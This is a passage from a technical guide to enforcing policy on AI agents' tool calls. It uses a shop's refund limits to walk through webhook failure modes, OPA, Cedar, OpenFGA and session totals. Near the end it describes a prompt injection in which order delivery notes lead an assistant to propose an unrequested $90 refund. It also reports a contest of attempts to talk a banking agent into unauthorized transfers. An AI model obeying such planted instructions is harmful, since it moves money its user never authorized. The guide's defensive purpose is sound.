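The `failurePolicy` setting of a Kubernetes admission webhook determines what happens to a change when the service doesn't answer. `Fail`, the default, rejects the change (failing closed), and `Ignore` allows it (failing open). According to Kubernetes (2022), failing closed keeps an attacker from bypassing the check by disabling the service, but it can disrupt the whole cluster. The article suggests that critical checks fail closed and less critical ones fail open. At the shop, the refund limits should fail closed, while a webhook that counts refunds for a sales report can fail open.

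A product installed on Kubernetes can behave differently from the platform's default when its webhooks are down. KEDA, which scales programs on Kubernetes according to demand, registers its webhooks with `Ignore`, according to the *Admission Webhooks* page for version 2.10. Kubernetes therefore skips KEDA's validation whenever those webhooks are down, unless the operator changes the setting.

Failing closed can also block a recovery. The Kubernetes documentation describes two webhooks that check each other's servers. If both go down, neither can restart, because the other must be running to approve it. An agent that maintains servers could get stuck in the same way if it needed approval from the decision service to restart that service. The documentation recommends excluding a webhook's own servers from its checks, and gives an example of an emergency exception for users with a "breakglass"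 permission.

An exemption from a webhook check must not depend on a value the caller can set. Kubernetes warns that if a webhook applies only to objects with a certain label, users may be able to avoid it by changing the label.

Agent products differ in what they do when a check fails. The table also includes ai-tool-guard's *External Backends*, which documents a TypeScript library that can consult an outside service.

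| Product | Result when no decision arrives |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, HTTP hook | the call continues to the ordinary permission rules, unless `onFailure` is "block" |
| Claude Agent SDK, callback hook that times out | blocks the call |
| Arcade | blocks or allows, as the operator chooses for each hook |
| Veto, approval request that times out | denies if set to "block", runs the call if set to "allow" |
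| ai-tool-guard | passes the error to the application and never turns it into "allow" |

Veto labels "block" as the safe default. If the shop chose "allow" and kept the 30-second limit, the $400 refund would go through whenever the support lead didn't respond in time, such as during lunch.

Claude Code's `onFailure` setting requires version 2.1.295 or later and applies only to shell command and HTTP hooks. If a hook calls a tool on an MCP server and the server returns an error, the refund continues to the ordinary permission rules. The same happens if a bug makes the service send an HTTP hook successful responses with empty bodies, even when the hook is set to "block", because Anthropic counts such a response as "no decision" and not as a failure. The shop can check for these problems by stopping the service in a test environment, or making it send bad replies, and then proposing a refund.

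### What the service receives and returns

Arcade calls an operator's webhooks at three points. The access hook runs when the agent requests its list of tools, and it returns the ones the agent may see. The shop could use it to hide issue_refund from visitors who haven't signed in. Arcade caches the answer but checks again before running a tool in case permissions have changed.

The pre-execution hook receives the tool's name and version, the arguments and the user's identity. It can allow the call, change the arguments or deny the call with a reason. It has no response for escalating a call to a person, so the shop would have to work around this. Its webhook could deny the $400 refund with the message "waiting for a support lead", record the request, and allow the refund when the agent proposed it again after approval. The webhook would have to recognize the second call by its order, amount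 and destination.

The post-execution hook receives the tool's output before the model does. It can remove parts of the output, such as a full card number, or replace all of it with an error message. It can't prevent an action such as a refund, because the tool has already run. If the hook failed closed after a successful refund, the agent would presumably see an error and might try to refund the customer again.

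An operator can attach several hooks at the same point. They run in a fixed order, each receives earlier hooks' changes, and the first denial stops the chain. The refund limit belongs in the last hook before execution, so that no later hook can change the amount. Kubernetes enforces this order by running webhooks that modify an object before those that only validate it. The shop can use Arcade's dry-run mode, which is similar to Vercel's shadow mode, to measure the webhook's delay on real requests.

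With ai-tool-guard, the developer writes only one function, `evaluate`, which receives the tool's name, its arguments, user attributes supplied by the application, and session data such as a risk score. It returns "allow", "deny" or "require-approval", along with a reason and the names of the matching rules. The function can call a webhook, query a database or consult a policy engine.

The library then applies its own local rules and uses the stricter result. If the shop kept a local rule denying refunds above $1,000, that rule would still apply even if someone entered the wrong limit on the decision service. ai-tool-guard also provides sample code for Open Policy Agent, but the sample converts the engine's answer only to "allow" or "deny". If the shop copied it unchanged, the service could never send the $400 refund to a support lead.

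### The Open Agent Passport

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a hosted decision service and reports tests of its speed and resistance to attack. Uchibeke discloses in the paper that he founded APort Technologies, which operates the service and ran the tests. The design, the Open Agent Passport, is an open specification that other companies can implement.

A passport is a signed file that lists an agent's capabilities and limits. The paper's example permits payments of up to $5,000 each. A policy pack contains the rules for one kind of action, such as refunds. For each tool call, the algorithm goes through these steps and stops at the first one that applies:

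1. Deny the call if the passport is not active.
2. Deny it if the passport doesn't list the required capability.
3. Deny it if no policy pack exists for that capability.
4. Deny it if the passport's verification level is lower than the pack requires. The levels range from an unverified claim of identity to checked financial records.
5. Deny it if any rule in the pack finds a violation, such as an amount above the limit.
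6. Escalate it if the passport requires approval.
7. Otherwise, allow it.

Each outcome produces a signed log entry. The rules can compare numbers and check whether a value is on a list, but they can't use loops or outside data, so the same input always gives the same answer. If the service is unavailable, the specification requires a denial, though an operator can choose to fail open during development or migration.

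The shop's refund policy doesn't fit this algorithm easily. As written, the approval requirement in step 6 is a single passport setting that doesn't depend on the amount, so the service would escalate a $60 refund as well as the $400 one. The rules can use only the call's arguments and the passport's limits, so the enforcement point would still have to supply the original card for the destination rule. APort's implementation also omits step 6, so operators who need human approval have to build it into their applications.

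Uchibeke measured 1,000 requests for each way of running the check. The hosted service had a median of 53 milliseconds, and 99% of requests finished within 77. These figures exclude the time requests and responses spend travelling between the client and APort's servers. Looking up the passport took about 20 milliseconds, evaluating the policy 15, signing the decision 10 and HTTP processing the remaining 8. If the network round trip added 40 milliseconds, the shop would wait about 93.

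Local evaluation needs no network but was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 358. Uchibeke attributes this to the overhead of running Python as a separate process. A local program that stayed running between calls could probably avoid much of the delay, so the comparison doesn't show that hosted services are inherently faster. A local check would also keep order details from an outside company. Either figure is small compared with a typical tool call, which takes from 200 milliseconds to several seconds according to the paper.

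The attack data come from a public contest in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. An unnamed frontier model handled the conversation, and the passport service decided whether each proposed transfer could run. By March 2026, the contest had produced 1,151 sessions and 4,437 decisions across five levels of difficulty. The paper compares the easiest level with the hardest:

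| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the service | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 | 0 |
| Success rate | 74.6% | 0% |

Under the permissive policy, which had high limits and accepted any recipient, the service allowed 581 of the 586 transfers it checked. Seven more wins date from before APort had fully connected the service. The 74.6% therefore mostly measures how often people could persuade the model.

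At the other extreme, the paper describes the restrictive policy as "zero capabilities, $0 limit". Under the algorithm, an agent with no capabilities fails at step 2 whatever it proposes, so nobody could have won without bypassing the check. A later passage says the policy permits transfers to approved recipients within the passport's limits, but a $0 limit would still rule out any real payment. The equivalent at the shop would be a support agent that can't issue refunds, which would block fraudulent claims but also legitimate ones, such as a claim for a broken coffee machine.

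The result shows that participants couldn't talk their way past the enforcement point, even for a $5,000 prize. However, Uchibeke notes that they mostly tried social engineering and didn't attack the protocol. They also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed in skill or persistence.

A better test would use a policy that permits some transfers and count both the fraudulent payments that get through and the legitimate ones that the service blocks. The contest's three middle levels may have come closer to this. Subtracting the two reported levels from the totals leaves 1,940 decisions, 503 of them denials. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 1,437 were successful attacks.

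## Policy engines: Open Policy Agent, Cedar and relationship-based checks

A policy engine keeps rules such as the refund limits in files separate from the decision service's code. The shop can review, test and version these files separately, and an auditor can find the current limit without reading a program. Engineers call this policy as code.

Open Policy Agent's language can express almost any condition. Cedar's language is smaller, which lets a program check the rules for mistakes. OpenFGA checks stored relationships, such as which employee handles which region.

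### How Open Policy Agent decides

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. In *Language Introduction*, Hinrichs and Sandall show how an enforcement point consults OPA by sending an HTTP POST to an address that names the decision it wants, with the request under the key `input`. OPA replies with a JSON object whose `result` can hold any JSON value, so it can return any of the shop's three answers.

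OPA combines the input with data that the operator has loaded beforehand and with rules written in a language called Rego. The shop can keep its limits in the data:

```json
{
  "limits": {
    "automatic": 100,
    "with_lead": 1000
  }
}
```

The rules can then use the AuthZEN request that the enforcement point already builds:

```rego
package shop.refunds

default decision := {
    "decision": "deny",
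    "reason": "The refund policy does not permit this refund"
}

decision := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    valid_refund
    input.action.properties.amount <= data.limits.automatic
}

decision := {
    "decision": "requires-approval",
    "reason": "A support lead must approve this refund"
} if {
    valid_refund
    input.action.properties.amount > data.limits.automatic
    input.action.properties.amount <= data.limits.with_lead
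}

valid_refund if {
    input.action.name == "issue_refund"
    input.action.properties.amount > 0
    input.action.properties.destination == input.resource.properties.paid_with
    input.resource.properties.customer == input.context.signed_in_customer
}
```

According to Aserto's introduction to Rego, a rule applies only if all the conditions inside its braces hold, and rules with the same name are alternatives. If neither `decision` rule applies, OPA returns the default, a denial.

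For the $400 refund on order 1182, OPA first works out `valid_refund`. The tool is issue_refund, the amount is positive, the destination matches the card that paid, and the order belongs to the signed-in customer. The "allow" rule fails because 400 is more than 100. The approval rule succeeds because 400 lies between the two limits, and OPA returns this:

```json
{
  "result": {
    "decision": "requires-approval",
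    "reason": "A support lead must approve this refund"
  }
}
```

The same rules handle the other refunds:

| Refund | `valid_refund` | Rule that applies | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 to card-5519 | true | above $100, up to $1,000 | requires-approval |
| $90 to card-5519 | true | up to $100 | allow |
| $400 to a new account | undefined | none | deny |

"Undefined" in the last row is Rego's result when a rule's conditions don't hold. A condition that refers to a missing field is also undefined, so if the order lookup failed and `paid_with` were absent, `valid_refund` would be undefined and OPA would deny the refund.

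A developer could easily lose this protection by writing the destination rule as a check for mismatches. Suppose the policy allowed every refund within the limits unless a separate rule found that `destination != paid_with`. If `paid_with` were missing, that comparison would also be undefined, so the rule would never apply and the shop would pay. It is safer to allow a refund only when the two values match.

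### Testing the rules

OPA includes a test runner, `opa test`, which evaluates a policy against invented requests. It needs no agent and no language model. This test checks a refund of exactly $100:

```rego
package shop.refunds

test_refund_at_automatic_limit if {
    decision.decision == "allow" with input as {
        "action": {
            "name": "issue_refund",
            "properties": {"amount": 100, "destination": "card-5519"}
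        },
        "resource": {
            "properties": {"paid_with": "card-5519", "customer": "cust-2071"}
        },
        "context": {"signed_in_customer": "cust-2071"}
    }
}
```

The developer runs it with `opa test policy.rego policy_test.rego data.json`. If someone later changes `<=` to `<` in the "allow" rule, a $100 refund matches no rule, because the "allow" rule now requires less than $100 and the approval rule requires more. OPA returns the default denial and the test fails. The three refunds in the table would still get the right answers, since none is close to a limit.

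The test also catches overlapping rules. If the approval rule used `>=` and the "allow" rule still used `<=`, both would apply to a $100 refund with different results, and OPA would report an error instead of choosing one. The command loads the real data file, so the test would also fail if a typo set the automatic limit to 10.

Vercel calls such tests the main reason to prefer policy as code to rules inside the application. But these tests only cover cases somebody thought of, so the shop should at least test each limit, the amount just above it, a wrong card and a wrong customer.

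### Evaluation time

Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* reports a benchmark of a small policy that looks up a user's roles and checks whether one of them permits an action. Over 27,295 runs, the median evaluation took about 36 microseconds, 99% finished within about 134, and the slowest took about 336. These figures exclude policy loading, compilation and any network requests, and the page doesn't state the hardware.

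In a single command-line run of the same policy, OPA took about 3 milliseconds to load, parse and compile the policy and about 0.4 milliseconds to evaluate it. A harness that started OPA for each tool call would repeat that preparation and add the program's startup time, so the engine should stay running between calls.

A policy can become much slower if it searches through long lists. If the shop stored its employees in an array, OPA would have to go through the entries to find one, whereas an object keyed by employee number allows a direct lookup. Capital One's *Optimizing OPA performance* reports 99% faster execution after such a change. A rule can also call another service during evaluation with `http.send`, and the decision then takes at least as long as that service takes to respond.

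The shop can load only as much data as fits in memory. According to Open Policy Agent, JSON data takes up about 20 times as much space in memory as on disk, so 8 MB describing 100,000 permissions would need about 160 MB. A shop with millions of orders would do better to load only small tables, such as the limits, and have the enforcement point look up one order and send it in the input, as in the example.

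### Where to run OPA

When an evaluation takes 36 microseconds, the connection to the engine usually adds more delay than the rules do. Open Policy Agent's *Integrating OPA* recommends running OPA on the same host as the application, either as a background program or as a sidecar, a container that runs beside the application's own. Developers can also embed OPA as a library in a Go program, or compile the rules to WebAssembly, a binary format that programs in many languages can run.

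| Arrangement | Added delay | When a rule change arrives | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared server | a network round trip | when that server loads the new rules | no decision |
| Sidecar | a request within the host | when each copy downloads the new rules | decides by its last rules |
| Go library | a function call | when the program downloads new rules, or at its next release | decides by its last rules |
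| WebAssembly | a function call | when the application loads the new file | decides by its last rules |

Published comparisons of these delays are scarce. An older version of Open Policy Agent's documentation rates the HTTP interface "fast", the Go library "faster" and WebAssembly "fastest", without figures. ONAP, an open source project for telecom networks, tested two prototypes with 10 users for 20 minutes. The prototype with an embedded library averaged 273 decisions a second and the one with a sidecar averaged 156, either of which would be ample for a support desk.

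OPA can download its rules and data in an archive called a bundle. A sample configuration in Open Policy Agent's *Management APIs* checks for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds. With long polling, the bundle server holds OPA's request open until it has an update, so a change can arrive almost immediately. The operator can also have OPA verify a signature on each bundle, which stops someone who breaks into the bundle server from installing more permissive rules.

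A sidecar that works offline may enforce outdated rules. Suppose the shop discovers that customers are manipulating the support agent and lowers the automatic refund limit to $0. A sidecar that has lost contact with the bundle server will keep allowing refunds up to $100. If the operator has turned on `persist`, OPA also keeps the bundle on disk, so restarting it won't remove the old limit. To stop refunds in an emergency, the shop should revoke the agent's payment credential, which works regardless of the sidecar's rules.

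### OPA inside the AI SDK

Vercel's package for its AI SDK can use either a running Open Policy Agent (OPA) server or rules compiled to a WebAssembly file. A server lets a team change its rules without touching the application. With WebAssembly, the team has to compile the new rules and reload them in the application, but decisions don't need a network request.

The refund policy above uses a different input structure from the one the package normally sends, so the developer would supply a short function, `toInput`, to rearrange the fields. The application would also have to put the order record into `runtimeContext`, the object it fills in itself. If it did this when the customer opened the chat, the record would describe order 1182 even if the model later called the refund tool for order 1128. The policy would then also need to check that the order number in the tool call matches the one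 in the record.

When the result is "requires-approval", the SDK pauses the run and shows the policy's reason to the person who must decide. If the application discovers a tool through MCP and no rule matches it, a helper function sends calls to that tool to a person for approval. Without this, a newly added gift-card tool could run unchecked.

A second policy can control which tools the model sees. If evaluating that policy fails, the package removes every tool, so the support agent can still talk to customers but can't act. Vercel advises against using OPA for rules that depend on judging meaning, such as a ban on offensive language, because a text can break such a rule without containing any particular word.

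Vercel's sample rules omit the keyword `if` before the braces. OPA has required it since version 1.0 unless the operator turns on a compatibility mode, so a developer who copies the samples may have to add it.

### Cedar and rules that a machine can check

A Rego rule can search through data or contact another service during evaluation, which makes it hard to prove anything about a large set of rules. Cedar, an open source authorization language that AWS developed, is less flexible. It has no loops or stored state, so every evaluation ends, and a program can translate the policies into mathematical formulas and analyze all possible requests at once.

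Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` policy matches it and no `forbid` policy does. Without a matching `permit`, the answer is a denial. The order of the policies makes no difference, and AWS has proved these properties of the evaluation procedure by automated reasoning. The refund rule looks like this:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
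  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.destination == resource.paid_with &&
  context.signed_in_customer == resource.customer &&
  context.amount > 0 &&
  (context.amount <= 100 ||
   (context.amount <= 1000 && context.lead_approved))
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount > 1000 ||
  context.destination != resource.paid_with
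};
```

The `permit` policy would be enough today, because it already excludes large refunds and wrong cards. The `forbid` policy protects the shop from later additions. If a colleague writes a new `permit` that gives loyal customers refunds of any size, Cedar will still deny everything above $1,000. In OPA, the rules have to be written so that denials take precedence. The amounts here are whole dollars because Cedar's ordinary numbers are integers, so a shop that refunds cents would send amounts in cents, such as 40000 for $400.

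Checking the destination in both policies also guards against missing data. When Cedar can't evaluate a policy, for instance because the order has no `paid_with` field, it skips that policy and reports the error alongside its decision. If only the `forbid` policy compared the cards, Cedar would skip it for an incomplete order record, and the `permit` policy would let a $90 refund go to any account. Because the `permit` policy also compares the cards, Cedar skips it too and denies the refund.

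### Escalation with only two answers

Cedar's decision is always "allow" or "deny", the two decision constants in its Go library. The policy above handles escalation through the field `lead_approved`. The field is false at first, so Cedar denies the $400 refund. After a support lead approves the refund, the enforcement point resubmits the request with the field set to true, and Cedar allows it.

The enforcement point still has to know which denials to send to a lead. It can find out by evaluating the request a second time as a trial, with `lead_approved` set to true:

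| Refund | Not approved | Trial with approval | What the enforcement point does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 to card-5519 | allow | not needed | runs the call |
| $400 to card-5519 | deny | allow | asks a support lead |
| $400 to a new account | deny | deny | refuses the call |

The trial must never trigger a payment, because it only shows that an approval would change the answer. The real value of `lead_approved` must come from the stored approval for this refund.

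Cedar's diagnostics alone aren't enough to decide which denials should go to a lead. According to Cedar's documentation, a denial comes with the names of the `forbid` policies that caused it, or with an empty list if no policy matched. The $400 refund to the original card produces an empty list, and the one to a new account names the `forbid` policy. But a refund on another customer's order also produces an empty list, and no lead should have to look at that. The trial gives the right answer in all these cases, so it is worth the extra evaluation.

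### What automated analysis finds

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes several mistakes that its analysis tool detects. In one, a policy uses "and" where its author meant "or", so it permits refunds only when the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum. No customer can have two tiers, so the policy never permits anything. In another, one policy permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, but a second forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers, which cancels the first.

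The tool can also compare two versions of a policy set. In AWS's example, a policy permits bulk discounts on 50 or more items, except for limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition to the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The policy gets longer and looks stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old version would have denied. The tool reports the new version as more permissive. A reviewer reading only the edited text could easily miss this, and unit tests would reveal it only if they included such an order.

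Analysis can't show whether a consistent policy matches what the operator wanted. In an apparent example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy permits only amounts for which `context.input.amount < 500`, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. The tool would report nothing because the policy contains no contradiction. A careful operator would therefore use unit tests as well as analysis, since a test at the limit, like the one for the Rego policy, would catch the error.

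AWS also says that Cedar is fast and that its evaluation time in common cases grows in proportion to the size of the problem. It publishes no measurements with this claim, so there are no Cedar figures here to compare with the OPA benchmark.

### Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon's managed gateway for agents uses Cedar for its rules. The feature, Policy in AgentCore, appeared as a preview in December 2025, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, and is now part of the gateway. Once the operator attaches a set of policies, the gateway blocks every tool call that no policy permits.

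An administrator can write Cedar policies directly or describe the rules in ordinary English and have a language model draft them. AgentCore generates a schema from the MCP tool descriptions and uses it to check that the draft refers only to tools and arguments that exist. The analysis tool then looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and the model uses the findings to correct the draft. AWS says this loop significantly improves the drafts but gives no error rates. A person should still read the result, since a draft can pass every check and contain the wrong limit.

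AgentCore runs the analysis again when the operator attaches policies to a gateway, this time on the whole set, and refuses the change if it finds a logical error. The gateway also leaves out of the model's tool list any tool that the policies would deny whatever its arguments.

The policies can use claims from the caller's access token and the arguments of the tool call. Neither includes the card used to pay for order 1182. The shop would have to add it with an interceptor, a small program of its own that the gateway runs on each request. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS article, explains that the interceptor runs before the Cedar policies and can add data to the request for them to use.

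The same interceptor could add the support lead's approval. If the shop declared `lead_approved` as an argument of `issue_refund`, the model could fill it in, so the interceptor would have to overwrite any value it received. The gateway doesn't contact the lead, so the shop would have to build that step separately.

The gateway needs three permissions in the company's Amazon account to check the policies. If the setup omits them, the gateway denies every tool call, even those a policy permits, according to AWS. This fails closed, but the support team may spend a while looking for an error in rules that are correct.

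AWS has since let the policies use scores from Amazon's content filters as well as fixed rules. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes conditions in which Cedar compares each score, between 0 and 1, with a threshold, so the decision is only as reliable as the filter.

### Checks based on relationships

The support agent's limits apply to every order, but other permissions depend on how people, agents and resources are related. Suppose the shop also gives its employees an assistant that can issue refunds on their behalf. Alice, who handles refunds for the northern region, asks the assistant to refund order 1182, which came from that region. The enforcement point must check whether the assistant, acting for Alice, may refund an order from her region.

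A policy could list every employee and region, but somebody would have to update it whenever an employee changed jobs. Google had this problem on a much larger scale with shared documents, calendars and videos. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's solution, a central system that stores permissions as tuples, which are short statements of the form "this user has this relation to this object". The system uses rules to derive further permissions from the tuples, for example that anyone who can edit a document can also view it.

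OpenFGA is an open source system built on the same design. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* recommends giving each agent its own identity, because acting on behalf of a user is not the same as being that user. The shop could describe its situation like this:

```
model
  schema 1.1

type agent

type user
  relations
    define can_act_on_behalf_of: [agent]

type region
  relations
    define refund_clerk: [user]

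type order
  relations
    define region: [region]
    define can_refund: refund_clerk from region
```

The last line means that a refund clerk of the order's region may refund the order. The shop then stores three tuples:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| agent:staff-assistant | can_act_on_behalf_of | user:alice |
| user:alice | refund_clerk | region:north |
| region:north | region | order:1182 |

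When the assistant proposes the refund, the enforcement point takes Alice's identity from her login session and makes two checks:

```
check(agent:staff-assistant, can_act_on_behalf_of, user:alice)   true
check(user:alice, can_refund, order:1182)                        true
```

For the second check, OpenFGA finds that order 1182 belongs to the north region and that Alice is a refund clerk there. The call may proceed only if both checks pass. If Alice moves to the south, the shop replaces one tuple, and her permissions change for every order in both regions.

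Naming Alice in both checks prevents the assistant from using another clerk's authority on her behalf. The model could be extended to combine the checks, so that OpenFGA goes from the order to its region, then to the region's clerks, and then to their agents. But the same assistant may also act for Bob, who handles the south. If Alice asked it to refund a southern order, the combined check would return true because of Bob's access, and the assistant would be using his authority for Alice, which is the confused deputy problem again.

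These relationships don't cover the refund amount. The shop could attach a simple condition to an OpenFGA tuple to compare the amount with a limit, but a check would still return only true or false. For a $400 refund, the enforcement point could first use OpenFGA to check whether Alice may refund the order, then use the Rego or Cedar policy to decide whether a lead must approve it.

### Permissions for a single task

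OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* lets an agent start with no permissions. When Alice asks for the refund, the application creates a task, writes a tuple that lets this task call issue_refund, and deletes the tuple when the task ends. The authorization model can require the calling agent to be the one assigned to the task, so another agent can't use the permission.

A tuple can also expire after ten minutes or allow a limited number of calls. OpenFGA doesn't count the calls, so the enforcement point has to send the current count with each check. If two copies of the harness both sent a count of zero at the same moment, both refunds could pass a limit of one, so the protection against duplicate payments described for webhooks is still necessary.

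Someone also has to decide which permissions a task needs. If a language model chooses them from the user's message, a prompt injection could expand the permissions granted before any check runs. OpenFGA calls mapping intent to permissions an active area of research.

### Delay and revocation in relationship systems

Zanzibar shows that relationship checks can be quick even with very large amounts of data. At the time of the paper, it stored more than two trillion tuples and served over 10 million requests a second. During one week in December 2018, median check latency peaked at about 3 milliseconds, the 95th percentile at about 11, and the 99.9th at about 93. Pang and colleagues measured these times on Google's servers, so they exclude network time to and from the application. They cover checks that could use permission data more than 10 seconds old, which were about a hundred times as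 frequent as checks that needed fresher data. Zanzibar ran on more than 10,000 servers, and an ordinary OpenFGA installation won't necessarily match its speed.

Checks run faster on older data but can miss a revocation. In one of the paper's examples, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a check uses the list from before Bob's removal, Bob can read the new text. Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp. The application stores a zookie with each new version of the document and sends it with later checks, so Zanzibar can't use permission data older than that version.

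OpenFGA has no such token yet. OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes* explains that the cache is off by default, so every check uses current data. An operator who turns the cache on for speed can still request higher consistency for a particular check, which then goes directly to the database. Auth0 FGA is a hosted version, and its *Query Consistency Modes* describes two caches that each keep results for 10 seconds, so a deleted tuple may still count for up to 20 seconds. If the shop dismissed Alice, her assistant could still issue refunds during that time. Refund checks should therefore request higher consistency, even though this makes them slower.

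OpenFGA's documentation suggests choosing between the cache and the database according to when an object last changed, but its sample code reverses the condition, using the cache if the change is recent and the database if it is old. A developer who copied the code would get stale answers soon after a change, when fresh ones matter.

### The operator's work

Rego takes the most effort to learn. *Exploring Rego*, a book from Octopus Deploy, is nearly 300 pages long and has a section on common pitfalls, some of which a linter called Regal can detect. AWS claims that auditors without a technical background can read Cedar. That seems plausible for the amounts in the refund policy, but less so for a condition such as `principal.hasTag("customer_tier")`. OpenFGA's model for Alice and her region is shorter than either policy, but it is useful only if the tuples are correct.

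The tuples need ongoing maintenance. The shop's order system must write one for each new order, and its staff system must update them whenever someone joins, moves or leaves. If the order system fails to write a tuple, Alice can't refund that order and will probably complain. If the staff system fails to delete one, a former employee keeps her permissions, perhaps without anyone noticing. OPA and Cedar avoid most of this work in the refund example because the enforcement point reads the order afresh for each call, but every decision then depends on the order database being available.

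The engines also differ in how the shop finds mistakes. With OPA, it relies on unit tests and a trial period in shadow mode, and it can log each decision. Cedar adds the automated analysis. In OpenFGA, the mistake is more likely to be in the data, and the operator can look for it by listing which users can refund order 1182, or which orders Alice can refund. These lists reveal permissions that nobody intended to grant, which a test of one expected request would miss.

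## Rules that depend on the session, and language models as judges

The refund limits in the previous section apply to one call at a time. If the support agent issues ten $90 refunds to one customer, each is under the $100 limit, but the shop pays out $900 and no support lead sees any of it. Checking each call separately can also miss data leaks. The agent is allowed to read customer records and send email, but an email sent after it reads a record could leak the record's contents.

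Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that rules for agents should therefore take earlier steps into account. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent and its registered details, P is the list of steps it has taken in this task, s\* is the call it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of what the organization's agents have done. The result is the probability that the call would violate the policy. The $100 limit ignores P and Σ, so it applies to the tenth refund just as it does to the first. The paper is a conceptual proposal without experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, the company whose product it uses as its example.

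### A few stored values

Kaptein and colleagues store a few values for each task and update them after every step. Their examples are the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. Checking the full history before each call would take longer as the session grew.

Suppose the shop rates its data from 0 for public to 4 for secret. The agent reads a customer's address, rated 3, and then a public delivery page, rated 0. The stored maximum stays at 3. If the agent then tries to send an email outside the company, the paper's rule divides 3 by 4 and returns 0.75. The operator decides which scores let a call run, which pause it for a person to review and which block it.

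When several policies apply, the paper combines their scores as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is the probability of at least one violation if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return a mild 0.1 combine to about 0.65, which could block a call that none of them would block alone. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that Kyvvu's scores are only severity ratings, because nobody has yet compared them with real violation rates. They expect most policies to be yes-or-no rules, which avoid the calibration problem.

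The approval value is too coarse for refunds because the paper's rule lets a high-risk agent act externally once an approval step appears anywhere in the task's history. If a lead approved a $400 refund on order 1182, that step would also allow a later refund on another order in the same task. The shop still needs approvals that each cover one exact call.

### A running refund total

None of the paper's examples is a spending total, but the same method works. The shop could store how much each customer has received in refunds during the calendar month and apply its limits to that total. If a lead approves every request that reaches her, a series of $90 refunds goes like this:

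| Refund | Total before | Total if paid | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $0 | $90 | allow |
| 2nd | $90 | $180 | escalate |
| 10th | $810 | $900 | escalate |
| 11th | $900 | $990 | escalate |
| 12th | $990 | $1,080 | deny |

The lead should see the total along with each request, or she may approve ten small refunds without noticing that they add up to $900.

If the total covered only one chat, a customer could reset it by starting a new chat after each refund. With a monthly total, he would have to wait for the next month or open another account. The stricter rule also delays some honest customers. Someone who returns two $60 kettles in October now has to wait for a lead to approve the second refund.

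The policy engine doesn't have to store anything. The enforcement point looks up the total and adds it to the request, and a Rego or Cedar rule compares the total plus the new amount with the limit. The model must not supply the total, just as it must not supply the card that paid for the order.

### When calls run in parallel

A model can propose several tool calls at once, and a customer can open several chats. If ten checks read the total at the same moment, they all find $0 and all allow $90, so the shop pays $900 again. To prevent this, the database has to test the limit and raise the total in a single operation:

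```sql
UPDATE refund_totals
SET total = total + 90
WHERE customer = 'cust-2071'
  AND month = '2026-10'
  AND total + 90 <= 100;
```

The database handles simultaneous updates to the same row one after another. The first raises the total to $90. The second would raise it to $180, which exceeds the limit, so it changes nothing and the enforcement point sends that refund to a lead.

This protection makes refund decisions slower and dependent on one central database. A policy engine beside the application can normally decide without a network connection, but here every refund needs an answer from the database and has to fail closed if none arrives. Refunds to the same customer also have to wait for each other, though only for as long as an update takes. If a payment fails, the shop must subtract the amount from the total again. A crash before the subtraction leaves the total too high, which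 sends some later refunds to a lead unnecessarily but doesn't overpay anyone.

Some systems avoid the wait by working from copies that may be slightly out of date. Kyvvu's shared record does this, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. They suggest strict consistency only for the most sensitive rules. A refund limit belongs among those rules, because a customer who learns of the delay can exploit it by sending all his requests together.

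A stored total also catches only patterns that somebody anticipated. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview, searches agents' logs for other suspicious patterns. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026) describes an agent that lists an inventory 100 items at a time until it has retrieved the whole catalog. No single call breaks a rule, but a statistical check flags the session for its volume and repetition, and a language model then examines the session and identifies it as scraping. A detector like this might also notice the ten $90 refunds, but only after the calls had run.

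### Whether a call fits the request

Suppose Alice, the refund clerk, asks her assistant when order 1182 will arrive. Someone has written in the order's delivery notes that assistants must refund $90 for any delay. The assistant reads the notes and proposes a $90 refund to the original card. The amount is below the limit, the card is right, the customer has had no refunds this month, and Alice may refund orders from that region. The proposal passes every rule, although Alice never asked for a refund.

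A rule that checks the arguments can't distinguish this refund from a legitimate one, because both would have the same arguments. The difference is in Alice's request, which she wrote in ordinary language. Three recent systems use a language model to interpret such requests, at different points in the process.

All three assume that the user's request is legitimate. That assumption suits Alice's assistant better than the customer-support agent, whose user is the customer. If the customer lies about a broken coffee machine and asks for a $90 refund, the refund fits his request. Checks on the user's intent therefore can't replace the shop's own limits.

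### Sapien: a new policy for each task

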